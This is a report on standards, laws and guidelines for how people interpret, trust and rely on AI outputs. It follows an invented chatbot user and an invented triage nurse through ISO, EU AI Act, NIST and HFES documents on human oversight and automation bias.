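# Standards for How People Interpret, Trust and Respond to AI Outputs

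## What a standard is, and what happens between an AI output and a person's decision

Standards for how people interpret, trust and respond to AI outputs are a small and unfinished part of AI standardisation. Most AI standards set requirements for an AI system, or for the organisation that builds or runs it. This report is about standards for what happens after the system produces an output, when a person reads it, decides how far to believe it, and acts. Such a standard might govern how a chatbot words its uncertainty, or how a hospital makes sure that its staff catch a diagnostic program's mistakes.

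### Standards, laws, guidelines and company rules

To standards bodies, a standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is meant for common and repeated use, the people who wrote it reached consensus, and a recognised body approved it. This paraphrases the usual definition, which comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), a strategy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the same definition. A contract between two firms is not a standard in this sense because it covers one deal, and a research paper is not one because no recognised body has approved it.

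A standard differs from a law in that compliance is voluntary. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which the Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022) reproduces, uses "standard" where compliance is voluntary and "technical regulation" where it is mandatory. But once a regulation refers to a standard, everyone under that regulation has to meet it. The European Union's harmonised standards fall in between. A standards body writes them so that legislation can refer to them. A company may show by other means that it obeys the law, but if it follows the harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it complies.

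A guideline needs no consensus or outside approval. Government agencies regularly publish voluntary advice for companies. NIST produces a good deal of it, but its March 2026 presentation, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, distinguishes such advice from standards. A company policy binds only the company's own people. However, *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) counts "corporate standards" as a level of standard, alongside international, regional, national and industry ones, and notes that some spread until a whole industry follows them. Microsoft, Google and Apple have all published guidelines for designing human-AI interaction. These can be good documents, but each company can change its own at any time.

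### Who writes standards, and what goes into them

ISO has more than 250 active technical committees. Its members are national standards bodies, which choose for each committee whether to participate and vote or to observe and comment. The experts who draft standards mostly come from the industry concerned, while consumers are represented through Consumers International and within the national bodies. Zhao and Xu describe the usual process, in which someone identifies a need, a standards body accepts the proposal, a committee writes a draft, the public comments, and the committee revises the text before the body approves and publishes it. For AI, much of this happens in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC and the engineers' association IEEE run their own programmes. In the United States, private organisations lead standards work and the government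 is one participant among many, while in many other countries the state directs more of it.

Horizontal standards apply across industries, while vertical standards serve one sector, such as healthcare or transport. NIST expects sectors to need their own clarifications and adjustments even where a good horizontal standard exists. A horizontal standard could require every AI product to mark the uncertain parts of an answer, but people who know emergency medicine would need to decide how many missed emergencies are too many for a medical chatbot.

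Standards also differ in what they require. A process requirement obliges an organisation to carry out a step, such as assessing risks or testing the product with users, whatever the result. A performance requirement sets a measured result and leaves the means open. A hypothetical one might require that at least 95% of users whom a health chatbot advises to seek emergency care can state afterwards that this was the advice. A provider (the organisation that develops or supplies the system) could fully meet a process requirement by running a user test and filing the report, even if most people in the test misunderstood the advice.

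ISO tends to prefer performance requirements. Its guide for committees, *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, recommends writing requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where pertinent. NIST shares this preference but says that a performance requirement needs an agreed metric and test, and that process-oriented frameworks matter even more where these do not exist.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, process, person or organisation fulfils the requirements that apply to it. A laboratory may test the product, an inspector may examine it, or an auditor may go through the records. The supplier, a customer or an independent body can do the checking, and if an independent body gives written assurance of the result, that is certification. ISO itself does not certify anyone, according to its introduction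 for the public, also titled *Conformity assessment*. It requires a standard to be neutral about who checks, so that suppliers, customers and independent bodies can all apply the same text. It also wants test methods to specify how to choose the samples, where the pass mark lies, and how closely a repeated test should agree with the original. In a test of what users do, the samples are people, and two groups of people seldom behave the same way.

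### From output to outcome

The chain from an AI system's answer to the final result has six links: output, interpretation, trust, reliance, response and outcome. Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. An invented case, involving a fairly common situation, makes the links easier to tell apart. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients, cites a survey by the US health-policy organisation KFF in which 41% of adults who get health information from AI said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

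Ruth is 58. She came home from a long flight two days ago, and her left calf is sore and swollen. She asks a chatbot whether she needs a doctor. She should see one today, because the cause could be a blood clot. The chatbot might correctly tell her that a clot is possible, that she should have the leg examined today, and that she should call an ambulance if she gets chest pain or becomes breathless. Or it might wrongly attribute the pain to a strained muscle and suggest that she rest and see a doctor if it is no better in a week.

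The output is whatever the system shows Ruth, including the order and emphasis of the text. Her own message shapes it. If she writes only that her calf aches and that she walked a lot on holiday, a reply about muscle strain fits what she wrote but misses the clot. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a vague or misframed worry and a description that a clinician could use the "preformulation gap". Doctors close that gap by taking a history. In an old outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one finally accepted in 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot that never asks about recent travel leaves Ruth to close the gap herself.

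Interpretation is what she takes the reply to say, how certain she takes it to be, and what she thinks it covers. She might read the correct reply and treat its last sentence as the only test, concluding that without chest pain there is no hurry. With the wrong reply, she might notice the advice to see a doctor, miss "in a week", and book an appointment for that afternoon. *CARE-Bench* describes a user who writes "I feel dizzy" and gets a long answer that mixes self-care tips with emergency warnings. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, but at that point the user only needs to be asked a question, and it comes at the very end, where a dizzy person may never reach it.

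Trust is an attitude, in this case Ruth's belief that the chatbot will help her when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and means how far the chatbot deserves that belief. Ruth may fully understand the correct reply but ignore it because she thinks chatbots send everybody to the doctor to avoid blame. If she thinks instead that chatbots know nothing about medicine, the wrong reply does her no harm, because she ignores the reassurance and goes to the clinic as she would have anyway.

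Reliance is behaviour. Ruth relies on the reply if she follows it or lets it change her decision. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, rejecting a right one is under-reliance, and appropriate reliance means telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting accordingly. People often trust without relying. Ruth can believe the correct reply and still not see a doctor, because she can't afford to miss a shift. She can also believe the wrong reply and see a doctor the same day, because her daughter has already made the appointment. In both cases she would say on a questionnaire that she trusted the reply, and anyone who used her answers to predict what she did would be wrong.

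Response covers what she does after reading, which may be checking the reply, acting on it, asking someone else or handing the decision over. At work it also includes editing a draft or approving a recommendation. Ruth might accept the correct reply and ring her doctor's surgery but mention only a sore leg, so the receptionist offers her a slot next week. Or she might accept the wrong reply and walk to the pharmacy for painkillers, where the pharmacist sees her calf and sends her to hospital.

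The outcome is what happens to her and to anyone else affected, and it depends on many things besides the chatbot. She may get a correct reply and go to the clinic promptly, only to find that no scanner is free until Monday. Or she may get the wrong reply, spend a week on the sofa, and turn out to have only a strained muscle. The reply would still be wrong, because nobody could have known it was a strain without examining her leg, and the next person who gets the same reply may have a clot.

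### Where a test of the model stops

Researchers can measure how much good advice gets lost along such a chain. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to consult one of three large language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

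When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the figure fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model, partly because people left things out. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only partial information. The participants' final answers contained a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So in at least about half of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the participant's answer didn't include one. The group without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Chatbot users chose the right next step less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the group without a chatbot. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so their output on that question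 was already weak.

The participants were imagining their symptoms, and the three models date from 2024 and have long had stronger successors, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a current product. The final answers also don't show why people made mistakes. Someone who left out the right condition may have misread the reply, disbelieved it, or picked badly from a list. The lists were not much help, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only about a third of those were correct. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests the problem was trust, but most participants left no such clue.

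The warning about tests without people in them does carry over. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on medical exam questions matched to the scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Using a second language model as the patient did not solve this problem, since the simulated patients scored better than the real participants and their results tracked the real ones only weakly.

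Even the output is harder to test than it looks. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), as reported in *CARE-Bench*, tested ChatGPT Health on structured written cases. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes such tests because the clinician who writes a case has already picked out the facts that matter, which is much of the work of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The answer format also distorts the result. On a single case, changing it could move a model from 0% to 100% correct. A forced choice among four letters can make a model look worse than it would be in conversation with someone like Ruth, and a tidy description of the symptoms can make it look better.

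Listing a risk that depends on users' behavior also helps little if no users take part in the test. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of emergency triage tools for patients, counts over-reliance among the measurable risks. But it used cases written up from hospital records, without live patients, so it could not measure whether patients relied on the tools too much.

A standard that required only accurate outputs would pass every version of Ruth's story that begins with the correct reply, including the one where she waits at home until she has chest pain. A standard that required only good outcomes would hold the provider responsible for the clinic's missing scanner and credit it when the sore leg happened to be a muscle strain. A standard therefore has to cover the links between output and outcome. A requirement on a link is worth writing only if somebody can measure the link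 and the party under the obligation can change it. The provider can rewrite a sentence that people misread. A clinic that offers the chatbot on its own website is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and only the clinic can decide what its receptionist asks when a patient rings about a sore leg.

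## What existing standards, laws and guidelines ask

Many standards, laws and guidelines already address the person who reads an AI output. Most require or recommend that organisations give that person information, training, or a control such as an override button. Few call for measuring whether the person then understands the output or catches its mistakes, and those that do are mostly drafts or voluntary advice.

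Much of the law covers people at work but not people at home, so the example also needs someone at work. Suppose Ruth does go to hospital. Daniel, a nurse at the emergency department desk, uses a program that reads each patient's symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. It ranks Ruth as non-urgent, and Daniel can accept or change the ranking.

### Ergonomics standards

The oldest relevant standards belong to the ISO 9241 series on the ergonomics of human-system interaction. They apply to almost any interactive product, including ticket machines, websites and chatbots. Zhao and Xu identify several parts as useful for AI. Part 110 (2020) sets out general principles for interaction between users and systems. Part 112 (2017) covers how software should present information so that people can perceive and understand it.

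Part 112 comes closest to the interpretation link. A designer could cite it to argue that the words "in a week" need to stand out in the chatbot's reply so that Ruth doesn't miss them. But if the reply is wrong, clear presentation makes matters worse, because it helps Ruth understand the mistaken advice that she can wait. Designers of AI products therefore can't treat understanding and reliance as one goal, the way ticket machine designers can because their machines seldom show the wrong fare.

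Part 210 (2019) gives people who manage design processes requirements and recommendations for human-centred design over the whole life of a product. Part 11 (2018) defines usability by how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users reach particular goals. A team that follows these parts might well count how many people misread a triage message. But the team sets its own target, so two companies can both follow the standard even if one accepts an error rate that the other would reject.

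Only one part in the survey, TR 9241-810, deals specifically with intelligent systems. It was published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and covers robots and autonomous vehicles, sensors built into homes and offices, software agents that people interact with through an interface, and agents that act without any user input, for instance by tailoring adverts. It also considers how a person is affected when several such systems act on them at once and conflict. It identifies where and why ethical issues arise, but it contains no requirements because it is a technical report (TR), a type of ISO document that only provides information.

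### Control, oversight and teaming in SC 42

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. Most of the major standards on the sheet concern data, models, testing or management, and a handful concern the people who use AI systems.

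TS 8200 (2024) is a published technical specification on controllability. It covers whether people can observe the state of an automated AI system, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources the transfer uses, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify all of these. It applies to the response link of the chain because it concerns whether Daniel can take over, but it doesn't cover whether he will notice that he should. It is of little use to Ruth, because she can already ignore a chatbot.

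ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 with guidance on human oversight, the monitoring and control of AI systems by people who can step in. It is meant for all types of organisation and covers the whole life of a system. It offers advice and sets no test for organisations to pass. SC 42 agreed to put the project to a ballot in April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The vote on the full draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), opened on 24 November 2025 and ran for twelve weeks, and the German public enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. In July, Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development.

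Three further projects deal with "human-machine teaming", in which people and machines work on a problem together. ISO/IEC 25589 will provide a framework of terms, technical characteristics and design principles. The project began in April 2025 and has reached the committee draft stage, according to the German listing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*. ISO/IEC 42109 collects use cases. ISO/IEC 25880, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, will set requirements for organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. ISO has approved the project, and a working group has prepared a draft. Of the three, it is the most likely to affect how a hospital divides the work between Daniel and the program, but it is also the furthest from publication.

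ISO/IEC 25029 is about AI-enhanced nudging, meaning designs that steer people towards a choice without removing the others. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it will contain requirements for responsible nudging and "key indicators". These indicators might measure how far a nudge changes what people do, which would bring them close to the reliance link. The committee was still resolving comments in February, and the document was still in development in July.

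### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act binds providers and deployers. A person who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer, so the Act puts no duties on Ruth. It also gives her little help with the chatbot's reply.

**Article 4** concerns AI literacy and has applied since February 2025. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, know enough about AI for their work. The hospital would therefore have to train Daniel, but the article wouldn't require anyone to train Ruth. It also doesn't specify how to check what Daniel has learned, which a standard could do. IEEE's *Draft Standard for Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Literacy, Skills, and Readiness* (2026) defines essential competencies at several levels of proficiency, though someone who has passed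 a course on AI can still accept a wrong ranking on a busy night.

**Article 50** does apply to Ruth's case. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Other parts of the article require labels on certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Some US state laws on companion chatbots go further and require repeated reminders that the user is talking to an AI. But Ruth already knows she is asking a chatbot. She needs to decide whether to believe this particular reply about her leg, and a label that is the same on every reply can't help her do that.

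**Article 13** applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and necessary oversight measures. The accuracy figure measures the program alone, not how accurate Daniel is when he uses it. The instructions go to the hospital, and whether Daniel sees them depends on his employer.

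**Article 14** requires human oversight of high-risk systems and is the only one of the four that mentions automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Under paragraph 3, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains, either the provider builds the oversight measures into the system or the deployer implements them. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

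- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The item on automation bias applies in particular to systems like Daniel's, which give information or recommendations for decisions that people make. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets Daniel stay aware of the bias, but the item doesn't require that he resist it. If a notice on the screen reminded Daniel of automation bias every morning and he still accepted every wrong ranking, the provider could argue that it had met the requirement. A provider that gave no warning would find that harder to argue, even if Daniel caught every mistake. The item on interpretation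 is closer to being measurable, because a risk score has a correct reading and a tester can ask Daniel what he thinks it means. But the provider still only has to enable him to interpret it correctly.

Awareness is an odd thing for a law to require, and it is hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this difficulty and the Act's uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such requirements. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement in automated decisions.

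Article 14 contains one rule about how people must respond to a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, the deployer generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An auditor could check the records for this verification. Two people can still make the same mistake, particularly if both have seen the system's answer first.

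### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed delaying them in a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, but negotiators were deadlocked at the end of April. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View 30 April 2026* (2026) described the timeline for final approval as uncertain. The amendment came into force on 27 July. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that it delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Daniel's program could fall into either category.

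As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any provider. Companies that want to prepare have to work from voluntary advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA planned to update the guideline once the Omnibus had passed.

The amendment may have changed the literacy duty in Article 4. The Commission's original proposal would have removed that duty from companies and had governments encourage literacy instead, so a hospital that relies on the 2024 wording should check it against the amended text. Article 50 is not one of the high-risk duties, and it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

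### The European draft on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standard that should let companies show that they comply with Article 14. In February 2026, ETUC listed human oversight, logging and transparency together under Part 1 of prEN 18229, a draft "AI trustworthiness framework". In March, the Serbian standards institute registered a separate Part 3, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covered transparency and oversight. By July, Part 3 covered only oversight.

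The British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes Part 3 as mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August. Its table of contents shows much more detail than the Act, with clauses on how quickly an overseer has to react, on overload, and on what to do when no human could intervene in time. The draft distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the emergency department, these could mean auditing last month's rankings, checking the patients whom the program flags, and watching every ranking as it appears. Other clauses cover training material, help with interpreting outputs, and functions to disregard, override or reverse them.

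Clause 5.5, the important one for the chain, has parts called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 mentions awareness but not testing, so the draft goes beyond the wording of the law. If the test involves people who use the system, the draft is a counterexample to the claim that standards call only for information, controls and training.

How strong a counterexample this is depends on what the clause requires. Both parts start on the same page as the clause on interpreting outputs, which leaves little space to specify whom to test, on which tasks, and what score counts as a pass. The title "Testing for automation bias" could fit a performance requirement, under which the provider must show that overseers catch a certain share of wrong outputs, or a process requirement to run some test and record the result.

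The clause may also change. According to DIN, the German public enquiry ran until 7 October 2026. ETUC reported that another draft in the same programme, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough approval in the enquiry that closed in January. By July, Portail Qualité listed it as a published standard. A draft that fails to win approval can therefore recover quickly, though probably not with every clause intact.

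### NIST's risk profile and its documentation draft

In the United States, NIST's voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) lists twelve risks, including "human-AI configuration". This risk covers arrangements or interactions that lead people to wrongly treat a system as human, over-rely on it, become emotionally entangled with it, or avoid it out of aversion to algorithms. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only over-reliance, but under-reliance can also harm patients, for example when a nurse overrides every correct ranking.

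The profile pairs its risks with suggested actions. One is to evaluate whether operators and end users can accurately understand where content came from, which measures interpretation. Another is to keep monitoring the outcomes of human-AI configurations. An organisation that took these actions seriously would have to study real users. However, the profile is voluntary and sets no level that users should reach.

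NIST's more recent work is less directly about users. In July 2026 it released a draft on public documentation for AI, with consistent templates for describing datasets and models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that the draft is the first in a pilot project. NIST collects public input, in this case until 16 September, and later gives a finished draft to a standards body as a proposal for a voluntary standard. NIST hopes that standard documentation will strengthen trust in datasets and models, which is an improvement only if they deserve it. The documentation might strengthen trust among the hospital's buyers, who could use it to compare two products, but Daniel is unlikely to read it between patients.

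### HAISTE, a proposed standard for testing people and AI together

The most direct attempt to standardise tests with people comes from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body that the American National Standards Institute has accredited to develop standards. Its working group began in October 2024, and the project became public in August 2025 with HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025). The full name is Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation, or HAISTE. It would treat an AI system and the people around it as a joint system and test three things:

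- how the AI behaves, and whether people can work with it successfully to reach their goals
- whether people detect the situations in which the AI is inaccurate, and react appropriately
- how the presence of the AI changes human performance in ways that could have unintended consequences

In the emergency department, testers might start by measuring how well Daniel and the program together sort patients. For the second item, they could plant some wrong rankings, such as a non-urgent label on a probable blood clot, and count how many he corrects. The third would catch subtler problems. For example, Daniel might ask patients fewer questions now that the program is usually right, and so have less information when it's wrong.

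The planned scope covers high-risk and low-risk uses, at work and elsewhere, and AI built with any technique, including fully autonomous systems. It also covers people affected by an AI they never chose to use, as well as deliberate misinformation and fraud. The intended readers are developers, testers, researchers and certification bodies. HFES excludes verification of the AI system alone, software security, legal compliance, privacy, and wider ethical questions such as effects on employment.

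Leaving out tests of the AI system on its own makes sense, because other committees are already working on them. SC 42 has a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, and Simmons & Simmons reported that Singapore proposed a part on generative AI in April 2026. HAISTE would cover what those tests can't. HFES expects testing to begin early in development and to continue after release as the system changes. It plans to organise this testing around its Human Readiness Levels, a nine-level scale standardised in 2021 for rating how ready a technology is for safe and effective human use. The outline also includes sections on classes of human-AI error, test scenarios, testbeds, metrics, training and design.

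Two features may limit HAISTE's use to someone like Ruth. In August 2025 the working group had 12 participants from the US Department of Defense, industry and academia, and its listed expertise is mainly in the military, aviation, shipping, roads and railways. Methods that suit pilots and train drivers, who practise for years on the same equipment, may not suit Ruth, who has one conversation with a chatbot when she is worried, although the scope includes both situations. HFES also describes the document as an "industry guidance standard", so it will probably explain how to measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes and leave others to decide how many they must catch.

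Progress since the announcement looks slow. HFES invited interested organisations to register for the consultation by 4 September 2025. In May 2026, its standards page had a link headed "Proposed New Standard" but no HAISTE draft. HFES was then collecting comments on a revised standard for computer workstations, which it had hoped to finish by the end of 2025.

### How the company guidelines differ

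The guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple date from May and June 2019, and Zhao and Xu list them item by item. Some of the advice is more specific about the user than the laws are.

Microsoft's 18 guidelines are organized by stage of an interaction. At the start, a product should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should ask or do less. A chatbot built this way might ask Ruth whether she had travelled recently before giving a view on her calf. When the system errs, users should be able to easily dismiss or correct the result and find out why the system did what it did.

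Google's guidebook puts more weight on trust. It advises designers to help users "calibrate their trust", so that they know when to believe a prediction and when to use their own judgement. Designers should plan for this throughout the product's use, because both the system and the user's relationship with it change. The guidebook treats whether and how to show the system's confidence as a design choice that needs care, because it can affect decisions. It also warns that people expect too much of products that seem human.

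Apple gives the most detailed advice on showing uncertainty. It says designers should usually turn confidence values into familiar terms or suggestions people can act on, since a bare number may not help, and should generally hold back low-confidence results. Google wants users to trust a system only as much as it deserves, while Apple's guidelines warn several times that poor results can erode trust. These aims can conflict. Apple suggests putting the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default so that people needn't read the rest. This is useful for tagging a photo, but in an emergency department, a preselected "non-urgent" would make it very easy for Daniel to accept that rating for Ruth without considering the others. Apple does make its advice conditional on the developer knowing how confidence relates to the quality of the results.

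None of the three lists, as released in 2019, sets a result that users must achieve. A general figure would be hard to choose, partly because, as Google's guidebook notes, people may see a recommendation system that is useful 60% of the time as a success or a failure, depending on who they are and what they use it for.

### Which documents ask for a measured result

The table sorts the main documents by the links they reach and by what they ask for.

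| Document | Latest status | Whom it binds | Main links | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9241-110 and -112 | Published | Voluntary; designers | Interpretation, response | Good interaction and clear information |
| ISO 9241-210 | Published | Voluntary; design managers | Interpretation to response | A design process centred on users |
| ISO/TR 9241-810 | Published | Nobody; informative | Whole chain, in outline | Attention to ethical issues |
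| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published | Voluntary; any organisation | Response | Controls |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | In development, July 2026 | Voluntary; any organisation | Reliance, response | Guidance on monitoring and control |
| ISO/IEC 25589 and 25880 | Committee draft; early draft | Voluntary; developers and users of AI | Reliance, response | Design principles; organisational steps |
| ISO/IEC 25029 | In development, July 2026 | Voluntary; organisations that nudge | Reliance, response | Responsible design and indicators |
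| AI Act, Article 4 | In force since 2025; check 2026 wording | Providers and deployers | Interpretation, trust | Training |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI | Interpretation | Information |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Interpretation to response | Awareness and controls |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Original date August 2026 | Providers and deployers | Interpretation, trust | Disclosure |
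| prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed October 2026 | Voluntary; mainly providers | Interpretation to response | Controls, training and a test for automation bias |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Published | Voluntary; any organisation | Interpretation to reliance | Suggested actions, some with users |
| NIST documentation draft | Comments closed September 2026 | Voluntary; developers | Trust | Information |
| HAISTE | Proposal; no draft on the HFES page in May 2026 | Voluntary; developers and testers | Interpretation to outcome | Tests with people |
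| Company guidelines | Released 2019 | Voluntary outside the company | Interpretation to response | Design advice |

Most rows fit the expected pattern. The exceptions are easier to judge if requests to measure something are separated from requests to reach a certain level. ISO's usability standards, NIST's profile and HAISTE all support measurement in users, and the European draft apparently does too. IEEE's P7010, which Zhao and Xu describe as a set of well-being metrics, also measures people, but only at the outcome link. None of the published documents in the table sets what share of users must understand an output or what share of wrong outputs they must catch.

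The European draft could become the first to do so, but only if its final clause includes a pass mark as well as a test. It would carry more weight than the others because it is linked to the AI Act. Even with a pass mark, the standard would do little for Ruth at home, because Article 14 protects people through overseers and her conversation with a chatbot has none.

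## Why standards on the human side are thin

The shortage of standards on how people use AI outputs has at least six possible explanations. Some appear in government plans and in companies' letters about those plans, while others are guesses about motives. An explanation that justifies not setting a pass mark may still be a poor reason for not requiring a test.

### Whether the science is ready

The official explanation comes from the plan for AI standards that NIST published in July 2024. The plan sorts topics into three tiers, using four criteria:

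- whether experts and others recognise a well-defined need for an international standard
- whether global involvement would make the standard better, faster or more widely used
- whether timely delivery would add much to its impact
- whether enough scientific work exists, or could soon exist, to support it

NIST places terminology, measurement methods, security and risk management in the first tier, for topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation. The second tier includes the energy use of models and conformity assessment. The third tier, "Needed, but requiring significant foundational work", includes techniques that help people understand how to act on an output. It also includes "human-AI configuration", meaning how people, organisations and AI systems fit together to make decisions. Even within measurement methods, NIST says that evaluating impacts on people in realistic settings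 may need more research.

NIST argues for waiting because organisations adopt voluntary standards only if they find them useful, and a standard written before the science is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Either nobody adopts it, or people do and it holds back innovation for little benefit. Suppose a committee required every triage program to show a confidence percentage beside its ranking, believing that this would lead nurses to question low-confidence rankings. If the percentage instead made nurses like Daniel more likely to follow the ranking, the standard would have increased over-reliance in every hospital that complied. A provider that removed the percentage to fix the problem would no longer meet the standard.

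Industry groups supported this reasoning. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 American chief executives, wrote to NIST in May 2024 that standards bodies should not set standards before the science is ready. TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, wanted standards based on scientific evidence rather than policy preferences, and warned against locking in methods too early. SIIA (2024), the trade association for software and information companies, said the urgent tier matched what it heard from its members.

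NIST made only minor editorial updates in the April 2025 edition, and the slides it presented in March 2026 still put "human-AI interaction design for decision-making" in the last tier. This ranking is an expert judgement. NIST applied its criteria qualitatively in 2024, said that readiness might need reassessment, and acknowledged that the field needed more work on how to judge readiness rigorously. The slides give no new reasons for the ranking and don't show that anyone has revisited it.

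By contrast, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), in a policy statement on AI guardrails, points to an "extensive research base" on supporting safety and good decisions when people work with AI. NIST had also drafted a document on how people experience trust in AI by 2021, when ANSI's *A Matter of Trust* reported on it. When NIST was drafting its general risk framework for AI, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley urged it to include the Human Readiness Levels, which were already an American standard.

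Researchers don't yet measure reliance consistently. Readiness scales have problems too. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) supports a separate check on whether users are ready, but warns that the assessment can be subjective and often needs the real system or a very good simulator. HFES may be right about how much research exists, but NIST may also be right that it doesn't yet support a pass mark.

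A better objection is that committees could set process requirements even while the measures are immature. A committee could require a provider to watch 20 nurses use its program, count the wrong rankings they accept, and publish the count. The committee wouldn't need to know why the nurses went wrong or what count is good enough. NIST itself says process frameworks matter most where metrics are missing. The procedures need not be new, either. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes applying the human-centred design approach of ISO 9241-210 to the evaluation of people working with AI.

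NIST acknowledges that waiting also has drawbacks. A standard can arrive after the technology has moved on, or after the leading companies have built up infrastructure and market power. In the meantime, each vendor decides how its product shows uncertainty, and customers get used to it. NIST suggests guidelines and technical reports as a quicker, less binding alternative. Some work continues despite the low tier. NIST contributes to the ISO/IEC project on human-machine teaming, and HFES has proposed HAISTE. Lack of readiness explains the missing pass marks well, but it doesn't explain why so few documents require any test with users.

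### Whether one standard can fit every use

Daniel may see the program's rankings dozens of times in a shift, while Ruth asks a chatbot one question when she is worried. The same sentence on the screen could affect them very differently. If results depend this much on the user, the task and the interface, a horizontal standard can't set a level that suits everyone.

Zhao and Xu make this argument by comparing self-driving cars with diagnostic tools, and conclude that a universal framework is not yet achievable. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adds in *Role of Standards* (2024) that each sector has its own applications, risks and terminology. Lane (2026) describes a related statistical problem in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written under an agreement with NIST. A standard that works in one setting may have no effect in another,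 and an error measure that is valid in one industry may miss what matters in another. Hiring software, for instance, may involve human factors that don't arise elsewhere.

AI clearly has many uses, but Zhao and Xu's inference that they are too varied to standardise rests on examples rather than measurements of how far results differ.

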